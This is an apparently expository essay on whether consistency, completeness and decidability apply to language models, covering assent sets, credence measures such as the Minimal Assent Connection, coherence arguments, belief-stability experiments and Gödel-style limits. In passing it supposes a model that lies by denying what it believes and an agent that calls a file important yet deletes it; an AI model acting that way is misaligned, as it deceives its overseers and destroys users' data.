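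A language model has no axioms, because its weights are numbers and none of them is a sentence. It has no fixed rules of inference, since it may draw a conclusion in one conversation and refuse to draw it from the same premises in the next. It uses English, in which a sentence such as "It is snowing here" can be true at one time and false at another. Its output is random, so it may answer the same question "yes" and then "no", and there seems to be no fact about which answer it accepts. On this view, it makes no sense to call a model incomplete. The critic adds that doing so is harmful, because it encourages people to apply famous theorems about theories to something that meets none of their conditions.

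The critic is right that a network's weights are neither consistent nor inconsistent. But a witness in court isn't a set of sentences either, and lawyers still ask whether her testimony is consistent. To show that consistency doesn't apply to a model, the critic would have to show that the model has no set of sentences comparable to a witness's testimony.

The definitions of consistency, completeness and decidability also require less than the critic suggests. A witness's testimony can be inconsistent even if she has no rules of inference of her own, because whether a contradiction follows from it depends on the sentences in it. A set of sentences can be complete without having recognisable axioms, as the set of arithmetical truths is. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* applies the term "decidable" to sets of axioms too, so a set can be decidable before anyone has drawn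 conclusions from it.

### Constructing an assent set

Parikh describes people's beliefs in a way that carries over easily to machines. On his definition, someone endorses a sentence if she chooses "yes" from "yes", "no" and "not sure" when asked whether she thinks it is true. A researcher can build a model's assent set on the same principle in six steps:

1. **Fix the model.** This means the exact weights, and also the software and hardware that run them, because small differences in rounding can change an output.
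2. **Fix the sentences.** The researcher lists the sentences to ask about, including the negation of each. She words them so that their truth doesn't depend on where or when someone asks. "It is snowing here" becomes "It is snowing in Canberra at noon on 1 July 2026".
3. **Fix the prompt.** She puts each sentence into the same question, such as "Is it the case that …?", in an otherwise empty context window, so that no answer can affect another.
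4. **Fix the decoding rule.** The simplest rule reads the probability of "yes" directly from the next-token distribution. Nothing is sampled, so randomness doesn't come into it. For a model that reasons before it answers, the rule could be to pick the most probable token every time, and to count the model as abstaining if it hasn't answered after 10,000 tokens.
5. **Fix the threshold.** She might require a probability of at least 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues say that a model "minimally assents" to a claim when the probability of "yes" is high enough.
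6. **Collect the results.** The assent set contains every sentence on the list that reaches the threshold.

If L is the list of sentences, the set is

A = {s in L : P("yes" | "Is it the case that s?") ≥ 0.8}

This definition settles whether any sentence on the list is in A, even though a chatbot's answers are random. But many users can't see the probabilities and have to estimate them by asking repeatedly. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.799, even a thousand trials won't reliably show that the sentence falls short. A is still a definite set, but these users can't be sure whether sentences so close to the threshold belong to it. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, avoid most of the randomness by setting the temperature to 0 and treating the models as deterministic, though they note that this is not strictly true.

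An assent set records which sentences the model accepts without explaining why, so it doesn't assume that the model stores sentences anywhere. This is an advantage, because it is hard to describe a thinker with imperfect access to her own information without making such assumptions. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it isn't obvious that anyone can do so in general.

### Five answers that cannot all be true

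Suppose a researcher asks a model about five sentences and their negations. The table below gives invented probabilities that the model answers "yes". The last column describes how the other four sentences could all be true if the one in that row were false.

| | Sentence | P("yes") | If only this one were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The platypus has fur. | 0.99 | The platypus is a bald egg-layer and not a mammal. |
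| 2 | Every species with fur is a mammal. | 0.93 | The platypus is a furry egg-layer and not a mammal. |
| 3 | Every species of mammal gives birth to live young. | 0.84 | The platypus is a mammal that only lays eggs. |
| 4 | No species that gives birth to live young lays eggs. | 0.91 | The platypus does both. |
| 5 | The platypus lays eggs. | 0.98 | The platypus only gives birth to live young. |

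With a threshold of 0.8, the model accepts all five sentences. Sentences 1 and 2 imply that the platypus is a mammal. It then follows from sentence 3 that it gives birth to live young, and from sentence 4 that it doesn't lay eggs, which contradicts sentence 5. But any four of the sentences are consistent, as the last column shows. Sentence 3 is the obvious one to give up, because the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs.

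Consistency therefore applies to an assent set, but testing for it can be laborious. Ward and colleagues test models on groups of three sentences, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". A model fails if it accepts the first two and answers "no" to the third. If it doesn't accept the first two, the test doesn't count, because the model isn't then committed to the third. This test would miss the problem with the platypus, because any three of those answers are consistent with each other. Checking larger groups takes far more work, since a thousand accepted sentences contain 499,500 pairs but about eight trillion groups of five.

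Completeness applies once the researcher has fixed the list. Suppose the model gives the negation of each sentence a probability of "yes" below 0.2. The assent set then contains exactly one sentence from each of the five pairs, so it is complete for this list. Logicians define completeness relative to a language, and the list serves as that language here. The set can therefore be complete without including a sentence about the capital of Australia, just as a theory of arithmetic can.

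A model's assent set is incomplete if the model abstains on some sentences. It may give most of its probability to "I'm not sure", or to a refusal on the grounds that it is an AI language model, as Hofweber and colleagues describe. Neither the sentence nor its negation then reaches the threshold. An incomplete assent set is not necessarily worse. A sensible astronomer, for example, would also abstain on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

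The threshold affects both consistency and completeness. At 0.9, sentence 3 drops out, and the remaining four are consistent. But the set is no longer complete, because it contains neither sentence 3 nor its negation. Raising the threshold can only remove sentences, so it can never make a consistent set inconsistent or an incomplete set complete. A researcher can always make a model look consistent by setting the threshold so high that the model accepts almost nothing.

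A set of sentences is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right answer about whether a given sentence is in the set. For the sentences a model accepts, the procedure is to run the model on the question and compare the probability of "yes" with the threshold. It always halts because the network performs a limited number of steps for each token. The set is also finite, since only finitely many questions fit into a context window, and every finite set is decidable. This is consistent with the undecidability of the set of arithmetical truths, because the sentences a model accepts aren't guaranteed to be the true ones.

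### Why contradictions do not spread

In classical logic, the five sentences about the platypus entail every other sentence, including "Pigs fly", so all of them are in the deductive closure of the assent set. The assent set itself contains only the five. "Pigs fly" would be in it only if the model gave "yes" a high enough probability when asked about it.

People are protected in the same way. In Parikh's example, someone holds that all men are equal and that Gandhi and Hitler are men, but denies that the two are equals. She still won't agree that pigs fly. Parikh calls a person "incomplete" if she fails to endorse something that follows from what she endorses, and it is fortunate that people with contradictory beliefs are incomplete in this sense. The term is confusing here, because he means that her beliefs aren't closed, not that they leave a question open.

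A language model can also write out the textbook proof that anything follows from a contradiction, and then answer "no" when asked whether pigs fly. Logic teachers do the same, so this doesn't show that the model fails to understand the proof.

Because the set isn't closed, it can also be repaired. Belief revision theorists call removing enough sentences to restore consistency "consolidation". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this works for belief bases but has no plausible counterpart for closed belief sets, where a contradiction destroys the distinctions a repair would need. One method is to find every minimal group of sentences that produces a contradiction and remove at least one member of each. The sentences about the platypus form such a group, so removing any one of them is enough. Logic doesn't determine which one to remove. Going by the probabilities, we would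 remove sentence 3, which happens to be the false one, but a model can easily be most confident about its mistakes.

### What the reply costs

Suppose the researcher adds "Think about possible exceptions" before each question, and the probability of "yes" for sentence 3 falls from 0.84 to 0.06, while the probability for its negation rises to 0.95. The assent set is now consistent and complete for the list. The weights haven't changed, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model itself was consistent. If the researcher instead asks all the questions in one conversation, each answer becomes part of the input for the next question. The ten sentences can come in more than three million orders, and each order might produce a different set.

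Some of these changes look like belief revision. If the prompt reports that a zoologist has found a mammal that lays eggs, one could check whether the change in the set of accepted sentences meets AGM's requirements. Two of AGM's postulates require the believer to always accept the new sentence and to revise in the same way for logically equivalent sentences. A language model may violate both, by rejecting the zoologist's report or by accepting it in one wording and ignoring it in another. People do these things too, and some logicians have dropped the first postulate because some claims are too implausible to accept. But many prompts don't report anything. "Answer as a Victorian schoolbook would" may change hundreds of answers without giving the model any evidence about animals, and no theory of rational revision covers such changes.

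Completeness, consistency and decidability are therefore properties of a model together with a procedure for questioning it. Calling a model inconsistent without naming the procedure is incomplete rather than a category error, like saying that a town is an hour away without saying whether by car or on foot. The omission is harmless if nearly all reasonable procedures give the same result, but a result that changes with every rewording reflects the procedures more than the model. Ward and colleagues caution that the consistency they observed may not carry over to other contexts or other ways of measuring belief.

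The critic also has a point about ordinary English, in which "Mammals give birth to live young" allows for a few exceptions, as "Dogs have four legs" does. If the model understood sentence 3 in this way, despite the word "every", its five answers could all be true. Before saying that a contradiction follows from an assent set, someone has to decide what the sentences mean and translate them into a language with precise rules. Two careful translators could disagree about whether the same answers are consistent.

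Finally, an assent set covers only a model's answers to questions. Parikh distinguishes belief in sentences from a kind of belief that shows in plans and choices, which a dog digging for a bone can have. The two usually agree, but a person can say that it is raining, want to stay dry and still leave her umbrella at home. Similarly, a model that operates other software could output "yes" when asked whether a file is important and then delete it, and the assent set would not reveal the conflict.

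## The Bayesian account: belief as a degree of confidence

Bayesians describe a believer by her credences, meaning how confident she is in each proposition, rather than by which sentences she accepts. Their central claim about beliefs held at the same time is probabilism, the view that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is below 0, every logical truth has a credence of 1, and if two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. So her credences in p and in not-p add up to 1, and she is never more confident in a proposition than in something that follows from it.

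A language model calculates probabilities for words at every step, which may make it look like a Bayesian believer. Researchers disagree about whether confidence in a proposition can be derived from those probabilities and, if so, how.

### Probable text and probable truth

A single token is usually too short to express a proposition, but a model also assigns a probability to each whole sentence, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The sentence's probability might seem a better candidate for a credence.

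The probability a model gives a sentence can't be treated as its confidence in the proposition, for two reasons. First, a long true sentence gets a tiny probability, and a shorter wording of the same proposition gets a much larger one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, calculate that a sequence of 50 words, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014. Second, a coherent believer is at least as confident that "Canberra is the capital of Australia or of Peru" as that "Canberra is the capital of Australia", because the first follows from the second. But hardly anyone would write the first, so a good model of text should give it a much lower probability.

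Aboulalaâ (2026) explains why in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The target distribution in pretraining is the relative frequency of each passage among all passages of the same length, so a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. Models may still have credences, but a researcher would have to derive them from something other than the probability of the sentence itself.

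### Four candidates for a model's credence

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a model is in some proposition p. There are four common ways to get a number:

| Candidate | How the researcher gets it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | Ask whether p is true and read the next-token distribution | The wording of the question, and other ways of saying yes |
| Frequency of "yes" | Ask the same question many times and count the answers | The temperature and the method of sampling |
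| Stated number | Ask the model for a percentage | The random draw that produces the number |
| Probe output | Train a classifier on the activations | The statements and labels used in training |

The first two are closely related. If the answer is a single token and the program samples from the unaltered distribution, the frequency of "yes" approaches its probability over many trials. But users can alter the distribution. Suppose the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are 0.9 and 0.1, or odds of 9 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so "yes" comes up about 99 per cent of the time. Doubling the temperature reduces the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Some programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which could make "yes" the only possible answer.

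Keeling and Street point out that a model's credences, if it has any, should depend on its weights and not on a setting the user chooses. They suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the whole distribution. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. In people the two generally don't match. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia will answer "yes" or "I think so" every time she is asked, rather than "no" one time in ten.

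A stated number avoids this problem, but it is also the result of a random draw, so a model that answers "90%" might have answered "80%" on another run. Keeling and Street therefore regard a single report as unreliable and find it more plausible to look at how reports cluster over many trials. A model may also just be imitating the way people talk about their confidence. Stated numbers are still quite informative in practice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief from many of its responses, and for the best models a single stated probability preserves over 90 per cent of that belief's predictive power.

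A probe's raw scores aren't probabilities, so researchers often calibrate them. They use a separate set of labelled statements to adjust the scores until, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements with a score of 0.8 are true. The score is then a good estimate of how likely a statement is to be labelled true. It doesn't show that the model is 80 per cent confident, because signals that aren't degrees of confidence, such as knee pain that predicts rain, can be calibrated in the same way.

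Researchers mix these methods. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for models that answer at once, and stated numbers for models that reason first. Comparing the two groups assumes that both methods measure the same thing. Some evidence suggests that different methods can agree. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) estimates how strongly models treat various entities as real, once from token probabilities and once by sampling answers and having another model grade them. Across 72 combinations of model family, training stage, method and type of entity, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.974, although sampling made the differences sharper. Agreement across these combinations doesn't guarantee agreement on each proposition, and two methods that both rely on the model's output could share a fault.

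### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection, a way to turn token probabilities into credences. It starts with the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?" and corrects that probability in two ways.

First, the model can agree in words other than "yes". Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.50, and all other ways of agreeing, such as "yeah" and "indeed", have a combined probability of 0.04. The probability of assent is then 0.54. If "no" has a probability of 0.05 and all other denials have a combined probability of 0.01, the probability of dissent is 0.06.

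Second, the model may neither agree nor disagree. In this example the remaining 0.40 belongs to replies such as "As an AI language model, I cannot address this". Hofweber and colleagues leave these out and take assent as a share of assent and dissent together:

credence in p = assent ÷ (assent + dissent) = 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9

They allow researchers to approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no", which here gives 0.50 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91. Researchers outside the companies that make the models often have to use an approximation like this. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek gave users the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, so outsiders could not add up every form of assent.

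Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula and reject it. They agree that a reply like "triangle" is uninformative about the model's confidence, but "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" are clearly informative. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.09, "no" 0.01 and "I'm not sure" 0.90. The formula again gives a credence of 0.9, although the model's reply would nearly always be "I'm not sure". Including these replies is also hard, because each has both a probability and a degree of confidence that it expresses. It isn't clear how to combine, say, a 70 per cent probability of "yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably".

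Hofweber and colleagues exclude such expressions so that they can ask whether a model that says "I am certain that p" really has a high credence in p. They couldn't ask this if the phrase had helped to determine the credence. This is a good reason to set aside "I am certain" when the model also simply agrees. It is less convincing when "I'm not sure" takes up most of the distribution, because the formula then ignores the best evidence of the model's confidence.

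Keeling and Street also object that any formula based on one wording of a question is arbitrary, because the probability of "yes" can change with the wording. A researcher could average over many wordings, or say that credences, like assent sets, belong to a model together with a procedure for questioning it. The second reply admits that credences depend on the wording, but a number that can change when someone rephrases the question isn't much like a person's confidence.

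Hofweber and colleagues also say that their formula measures only revealed belief, the belief shown in answers to questions. If a model could lie and denied something it believed, the formula would assign it a low credence in that proposition. To call the answer a lie, we would need a way to identify the model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. They are unsure whether such a way exists, though probes are an attempt to provide one.

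### Whether there is any confidence to measure

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who say a model is 90 per cent confident generally mean it literally, not as a figure of speech. If researchers only wanted useful numbers, calibrated ones would be enough. But some researchers worry that a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, and they want to train models that are honest about their own confidence. This worry makes sense only if the model has its own confidence to report.

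Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model can navigate a simulated environment through text commands and then describe it. Degrees of confidence about the environment might explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes show that a model's activations carry information about which statements are true, but so would the internal states of a system whose desires happened to line up with the truth. Even if the model's states are belief-like, they may be all-or-nothing. A credence attaches a degree of confidence to a proposition, and a probe can output a number between 0 and 1 whether or not the model represents such a degree.

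Keeling and Street conclude that even if models have credences, the numbers researchers ascribe to them may be generally false. This follows more easily if a credence is, as they assume, a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour. Decision theorists have another conception, on which credences summarise a person's choices. Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility relative to exactly one set of credences. On this reading, there is no hidden quantity behind the choices that researchers could fail to measure. Keeling and Street set it aside because the researchers they discuss rely on reports and answer frequencies, not on consistent choices. Someone who already thinks that belief is a pattern in behaviour could accept it, but would then need evidence of how models choose.

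### Why credences should be coherent

Suppose the model with a credence of 0.9 in p gets a credence of 0.3 in not-p when we ask about not-p separately. The two credences add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. The Minimal Assent Connection allows this because it takes each credence from a different question. Bayesians have two main arguments that something is wrong with such a pair.

The Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns bets. For someone with credence 0.9 in p and 0.3 in not-p, 90 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if p is true, and 30 cents for one that pays a dollar if p is false. If she buys both for $1.20, she loses 20 cents whatever happens, because exactly one of them will pay. If her credences had added up to less than 1, she would have lost money by selling both tickets.

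Nobody can pay a language model, but defenders of the Dutch book argument usually say that the loss matters only because it shows that the believer values the same thing in two ways. The two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, yet the believer would pay $1.20 for them. This reply doesn't require the model to want money, but it does require its credences to guide its choices, and a bare language model may not choose anything.

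The accuracy argument, which James Joyce published in 1998, doesn't mention choices. It assumes that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, where the truth counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. The Brier score measures the distance by squaring each error and adding up the results, so lower scores are better. We can compare the incoherent pair with the coherent pair 0.8 and 0.2:

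| Credences in p and not-p | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 | 0.9² + 0.7² = 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 | 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.02 whether p is true or false, so a believer can tell that her incoherent credences are less accurate than they could be even if she doesn't know which it is. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every case. For a coherent pair, no other pair is more accurate in both cases.

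The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the errors without squaring them, both pairs score 0.4 if p is true and 1.6 if it is false, and the argument fails. One reason to prefer the Brier score, which squares the errors, is that someone with a credence of 0.8 minimises her expected score by announcing 0.8, whereas with unsquared errors she would minimise it by announcing 1.

The argument also assumes that the believer aims at truth, so Hofweber and colleagues don't apply it to pretrained models, which could predict text well even with credences above 0.5 in both p and not-p. Experiments are needed to determine whether fine-tuned models meet the standard and whether they update their credences properly.

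### What becomes of completeness, consistency and decidability

Coherence plays the same role for credences that consistency plays for accepted sentences. If several sentences can't all be true, at least one is false, so a coherent believer's doubts about them (1 minus each credence) add up to at least 1. If we treat the probabilities of "yes" for the five sentences about the platypus as credences, the doubts are 0.01, 0.07, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.02. These add up to only 0.35, so the credences are incoherent. If each credence had been 0.8, the doubts would have added up to 1, which coherence allows even though the five sentences can't all be true.

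Like deductive closure, coherence requires logical omniscience, because a coherent believer must have a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated.

On the Bayesian account, a model is complete if it has a credence in every proposition, even if that credence is 0.5. The Minimal Assent Connection makes every model complete in this sense, because a network of the standard design gives every token a probability above zero, so there is always a ratio to calculate. We therefore learn nothing about a model from its completeness, since we would get a number even for a question in a language it had barely encountered.

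Some philosophers deny that a rational believer must be complete, because they think credences can be imprecise. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Someone who knows only that a coin is bent may have no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.4 or 0.6, and defenders of imprecise credences would represent her attitude by a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Critics reply that she still has to decide which bets to accept, and that a range often doesn't settle this. A researcher could assign a model a range by recording its credence under many wordings of a question. But a wide range might only mean that the model is sensitive to wording, not that it has little evidence.

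On the Bayesian account, credences are decidable if a procedure can calculate them. A computer can calculate a language model's credences, but computable credences cannot be coherent if they give the usual axioms of arithmetic a credence of 1.

### From credence to full belief

The simplest way to connect full belief with credence is the Lockean thesis, which says that someone fully believes a proposition if her credence in it reaches some threshold. The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, shows that if the threshold is below 1, someone with coherent credences can have inconsistent full beliefs.

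Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.99, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. A believer's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she believes that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. She is also certain, and so believes, that one ticket will win. These beliefs can't all be true. Her credences are still coherent, because the 0.001 chances of winning that she gives the 1,000 tickets add up to 1, which matches her certainty that one will win.

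Her beliefs stop being closed under conjunction before they become inconsistent. Her credence that tickets 1 to 10 will all lose is 0.99, which just reaches the threshold. Adding the eleventh ticket lowers it to 0.989, so she believes each of the eleven claims but not their conjunction.

In David Makinson's preface paradox, the author of a careful book believes every claim in it but writes in the preface that there are surely some mistakes. It is harder to deny that she believes her claims than to deny that someone in the lottery case believes a particular ticket will lose. If the book makes 500 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.99, her credence that they are all true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. She should therefore believe that at least one is false, but she can hardly stop believing everything she wrote.

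A language model is in the author's position because it accepts a huge number of sentences, some of which are bound to be false. If a researcher's list includes the sentence "At least one of the other sentences you accept on this list is false", a sensible model accepts it, which makes its assent set inconsistent. So someone who thinks belief is high credence shouldn't treat every inconsistency in an assent set as a failure of rationality. The inconsistency in the platypus sentences is still a failure, because the credences themselves are incoherent.

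Hannes Leitgeb tries to keep both the threshold and consistency. According to his stability theory, someone believes a proposition only if her credence in it stays above the threshold when she supposes any other proposition that she doesn't disbelieve. In the lottery, the claim that ticket 1 will lose fails this test. She has no grounds for ruling out that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, and if she supposes this, her credence that ticket 1 will lose falls to 0.5. The same is true of every ticket, so she doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

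The theory guarantees that a person's beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, but it also makes what she believes depend on which possibilities she distinguishes. If she considers only whether ticket 1 wins or loses, she cannot suppose anything about ticket 2, and her belief that ticket 1 will lose becomes stable. The book's author also has to give up either some of her claims or her belief that there is a mistake.

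### Measuring stability in language models

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turn Leitgeb's condition into a measurement in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. A model might give similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but if it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

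They tested 12 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The newest dates from March 2025, so all of them are well behind today's best models. The statements came from three domains: the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs and the definitions of words. Some were true and some false, and others concerned invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. The measurement works as follows:

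1. A probe on the model's activations gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. If "true" is the most probable, the statement counts as a belief. If "neither" is, the model suspends judgement.
2. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs. With three options it can be as low as a third.
3. For each belief P and each other statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, a second probe examines the sentence "Given x, P" and estimates the probability that P is true given x.
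4. The graded stability of P is the share of these statements x for which that probability stays above t.

If there are 500 other statements that a model doesn't disbelieve, and a belief stays above the threshold given each of 440 of them, that belief's graded stability is 0.88. The median across models of the average graded stability was also 0.88 for cities, compared with 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. Larger models weren't consistently more stable.

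A belief's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability (medians of 46 per cent for cities, 39 for drugs and 47 for words), so stability is distinct from high probability. The rest of the variation wasn't random, because the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or unusually fragile across different models. But Dies and colleagues tested all the models on the same statements with the same kind of probe, so they can't rule out that the statements or the probe produced the shared pattern.

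Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" were coherent. In every model and domain, at most 0.21 per cent of pairs were exactly coherent, but the probabilities were usually close to coherent values. Reaching the nearest coherent values would typically mean changing each probability by 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words. These figures are medians and concern two statements at a time, so they don't show that a model's credences are nearly coherent as a whole. They also trained the second probe on labels that follow the logic used in the test, so some of the coherence may come from the probe itself.

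Finally, they tested whether stability predicts how models respond to pressure. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged it three times with questions like "Are you sure about that? Could you check your answer again?" After each challenge they recorded the probability of the model's first answer. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.85, then 0.90, then 0.80, the changes would be 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, which average about 0.083.

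The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The median differences were small, at 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words. The 95 per cent confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, included zero in 24, and was entirely below zero in one. The direction is fairly consistent, but the results are weak evidence about any particular model. The challenges also contained no information, so they tested resistance to repeated pressure more than the effect of supposing that x is true.

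The scores depend on the method. In the logic that Dies and colleagues use, "Given x, P" isn't true when x is false, so doubt about x can lower the score even if x has nothing to do with P. A second method that corrects for this ranked beliefs similarly but put most scores close to 1. Leitgeb's condition is also stricter than their tests, because it covers every proposition the believer doesn't reject, including ones like "the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2", and they tested only the simple statements in each domain. Even a score of 1 would therefore not guarantee that a model's beliefs are consistent, and the beliefs could still be false.

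### Vague propositions

Some critics of Bayesianism think that credences are the wrong tool for most of what people say. For example, someone who knows that Canberra has about half a million people, and how other cities compare, may still hesitate over whether it is a large city. Giving the claim a credence of 0.5 suggests that there is a fact she hasn't found out, but she may know all the relevant facts. The arguments for coherence don't fit the case well either. Nobody could settle a bet on whether Canberra is large, and the Brier score needs the claim to have a truth value of 1 or 0.

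Approximations cause similar trouble. "Sunlight takes eight minutes to reach the Earth" is close enough for most purposes. Taken strictly, it implies that sunlight doesn't take eight minutes and twenty seconds, which is roughly the actual time. Probabilism requires at least as much confidence in that implication as in the original claim, yet a sensible person accepts the claim and rejects the implication. The critics conclude that claims can be true to a degree, and that we should often assess a whole model of part of the world instead of separate propositions. This approach might suit neural networks, which can carry a lot of information that nobody has managed to put into sentences.

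Bayesians reply that the vagueness lies in the language, not in people's beliefs. We can replace "Canberra is a large city" with "Canberra has more than 400,000 people", which is true or false, or we can be uncertain about what a speaker means by "large". Critics answer that the speaker may have meant nothing so definite, and that the replacement often contains vague words of its own. But their alternative, degrees of truth, is less developed. They admit they can't say what would make a claim 60 per cent true rather than 70, and degrees of truth don't combine as neatly as probabilities. The Bayesian reply seems adequate where someone can state the question precisely, as with the capital of Australia, but much less so where nobody can.

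A language model's credence can be hard to interpret because it can have several causes. If the Minimal Assent Connection gives a credence of 0.6 that Canberra is a large city, the model may lack information about the population, people may use "large" in different ways, or Canberra may be a borderline case. A researcher can partly separate these causes by putting the population in the prompt. If the credence stays at 0.6, ignorance of the population probably wasn't the reason.

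## What the theorems of Gödel, Church and Turing show about language models

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further sentences from them. Writers often cite the theorems as proof that language models must make mistakes, but a language model isn't a formal system. The theorems still limit how far a model's assent set can be complete, consistent and decidable at once, because the assent set is a set of sentences. These limits are severe for an imaginary model that accepts inputs of any length, and much weaker for a real one.

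### The theorems and their conditions

Gödel's first theorem, in the form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic is incomplete. Very little arithmetic is enough. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the successor of a number (the next number), such as the axioms that x + 0 = x and that zero is not the successor of any number. Q is too weak to prove that x + y always equals y + x, but the theorem applies to it and to every consistent formal system that extends it.

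Gödel's proof turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. In the coding scheme of *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 5, so the string "0 = 0" gets the number 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2,430. A proof is a finite sequence of strings, so it gets a number too, and the claim that a given sentence has a proof becomes a complicated claim about whole numbers. Gödel used this to construct a sentence G that is true exactly if the system has no proof of it. If the system proves only truths, it can't prove G, because G would then be false. So G is true, and the system can't prove its negation either. Rosser's version of the proof assumes only that the system is consistent.

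The set of all arithmetical truths falls outside Gödel's first incompleteness theorem only because it has no set of axioms that an algorithm can recognise. Some other theories fall outside it because they lack the arithmetic it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which is complete and decidable. Alfred Tarski showed that Euclidean geometry and the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication are also complete and decidable.

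The first theorem also doesn't show that any truth is unprovable in an absolute sense. Anyone can add G as an axiom, and the new system then proves it in one line. But the new system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and the same happens after every further addition.

The second theorem states that a consistent formal system with somewhat more arithmetic than Q cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. The theorem does not settle whether a given system is consistent, or whether someone could prove its consistency by other means.

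The most useful result for language models comes from *Undecidable Theories* (1953) by Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson. *Undecidable Theories* shows that Q is essentially undecidable, meaning that no consistent theory extending Q is decidable. The proof uses the fact that Q can represent any decidable set of numbers. For each such set there is a formula A(x) such that Q proves A(n) if n is in the set and proves "not A(n)" if it isn't.

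Suppose T is a consistent and decidable theory that extends Q. List all the formulas about a single number x as A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on. Let D be the set of numbers n for which Aₙ(n) is not in T. D is decidable because T is, so some formula on the list, say Aₖ, represents D in Q. If k is in D, then Q proves Aₖ(k), so Aₖ(k) is in T, which means k is not in D. If k is not in D, then Aₖ(k) is in T by the definition of D. But Q proves "not Aₖ(k)", so T contains that sentence too and is inconsistent. Both cases are impossible, so no consistent and decidable theory extends Q.

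Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can recognise every valid sentence of first-order logic and reject every other. A sentence S follows from Q exactly when "if the axioms of Q are true, then S" is valid. Such a procedure would therefore also decide what follows from Q, which no procedure can do.

### What an idealised model can accept

Suppose a model can take a question of any length and always answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" after a finite time. Its assent set is decidable, since we can find out whether a sentence belongs to it by asking the model. Suppose also that the model accepts the axioms of Q, and consider only the arithmetical sentences it accepts.

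If these sentences are consistent, they are not deductively closed. If they were also closed, they would form a consistent theory that extends Q, and no such theory is decidable. So the model doesn't accept some arithmetical sentences that follow from those it accepts. Further training may change which sentences it leaves out, but it will always leave out some while it stays consistent and keeps accepting Q.

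Suppose that the model never answers "not sure" about arithmetic, so that it accepts every arithmetical sentence or its negation. Then its assent set is inconsistent. If the set were consistent, it would also be closed, because if a sentence followed from the set without belonging to it, the sentence's negation would belong, and the set would imply a contradiction. But we have just seen that the set can't be both consistent and closed.

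An idealised model therefore has to abstain on some arithmetical questions, reject part of Q, or contradict itself. Each option is possible:

| How the model answers | Accepts Q | Consistent | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts a sentence only if the sentence has a proof of at most a million symbols in Peano arithmetic, which is Q plus mathematical induction | yes | yes, if Peano arithmetic is | no |
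| It accepts whatever would be true if zero were the only number | no | yes | yes |
| It follows the first policy where it can, and otherwise picks the sentence or its negation by a fixed rule | yes | no | yes |

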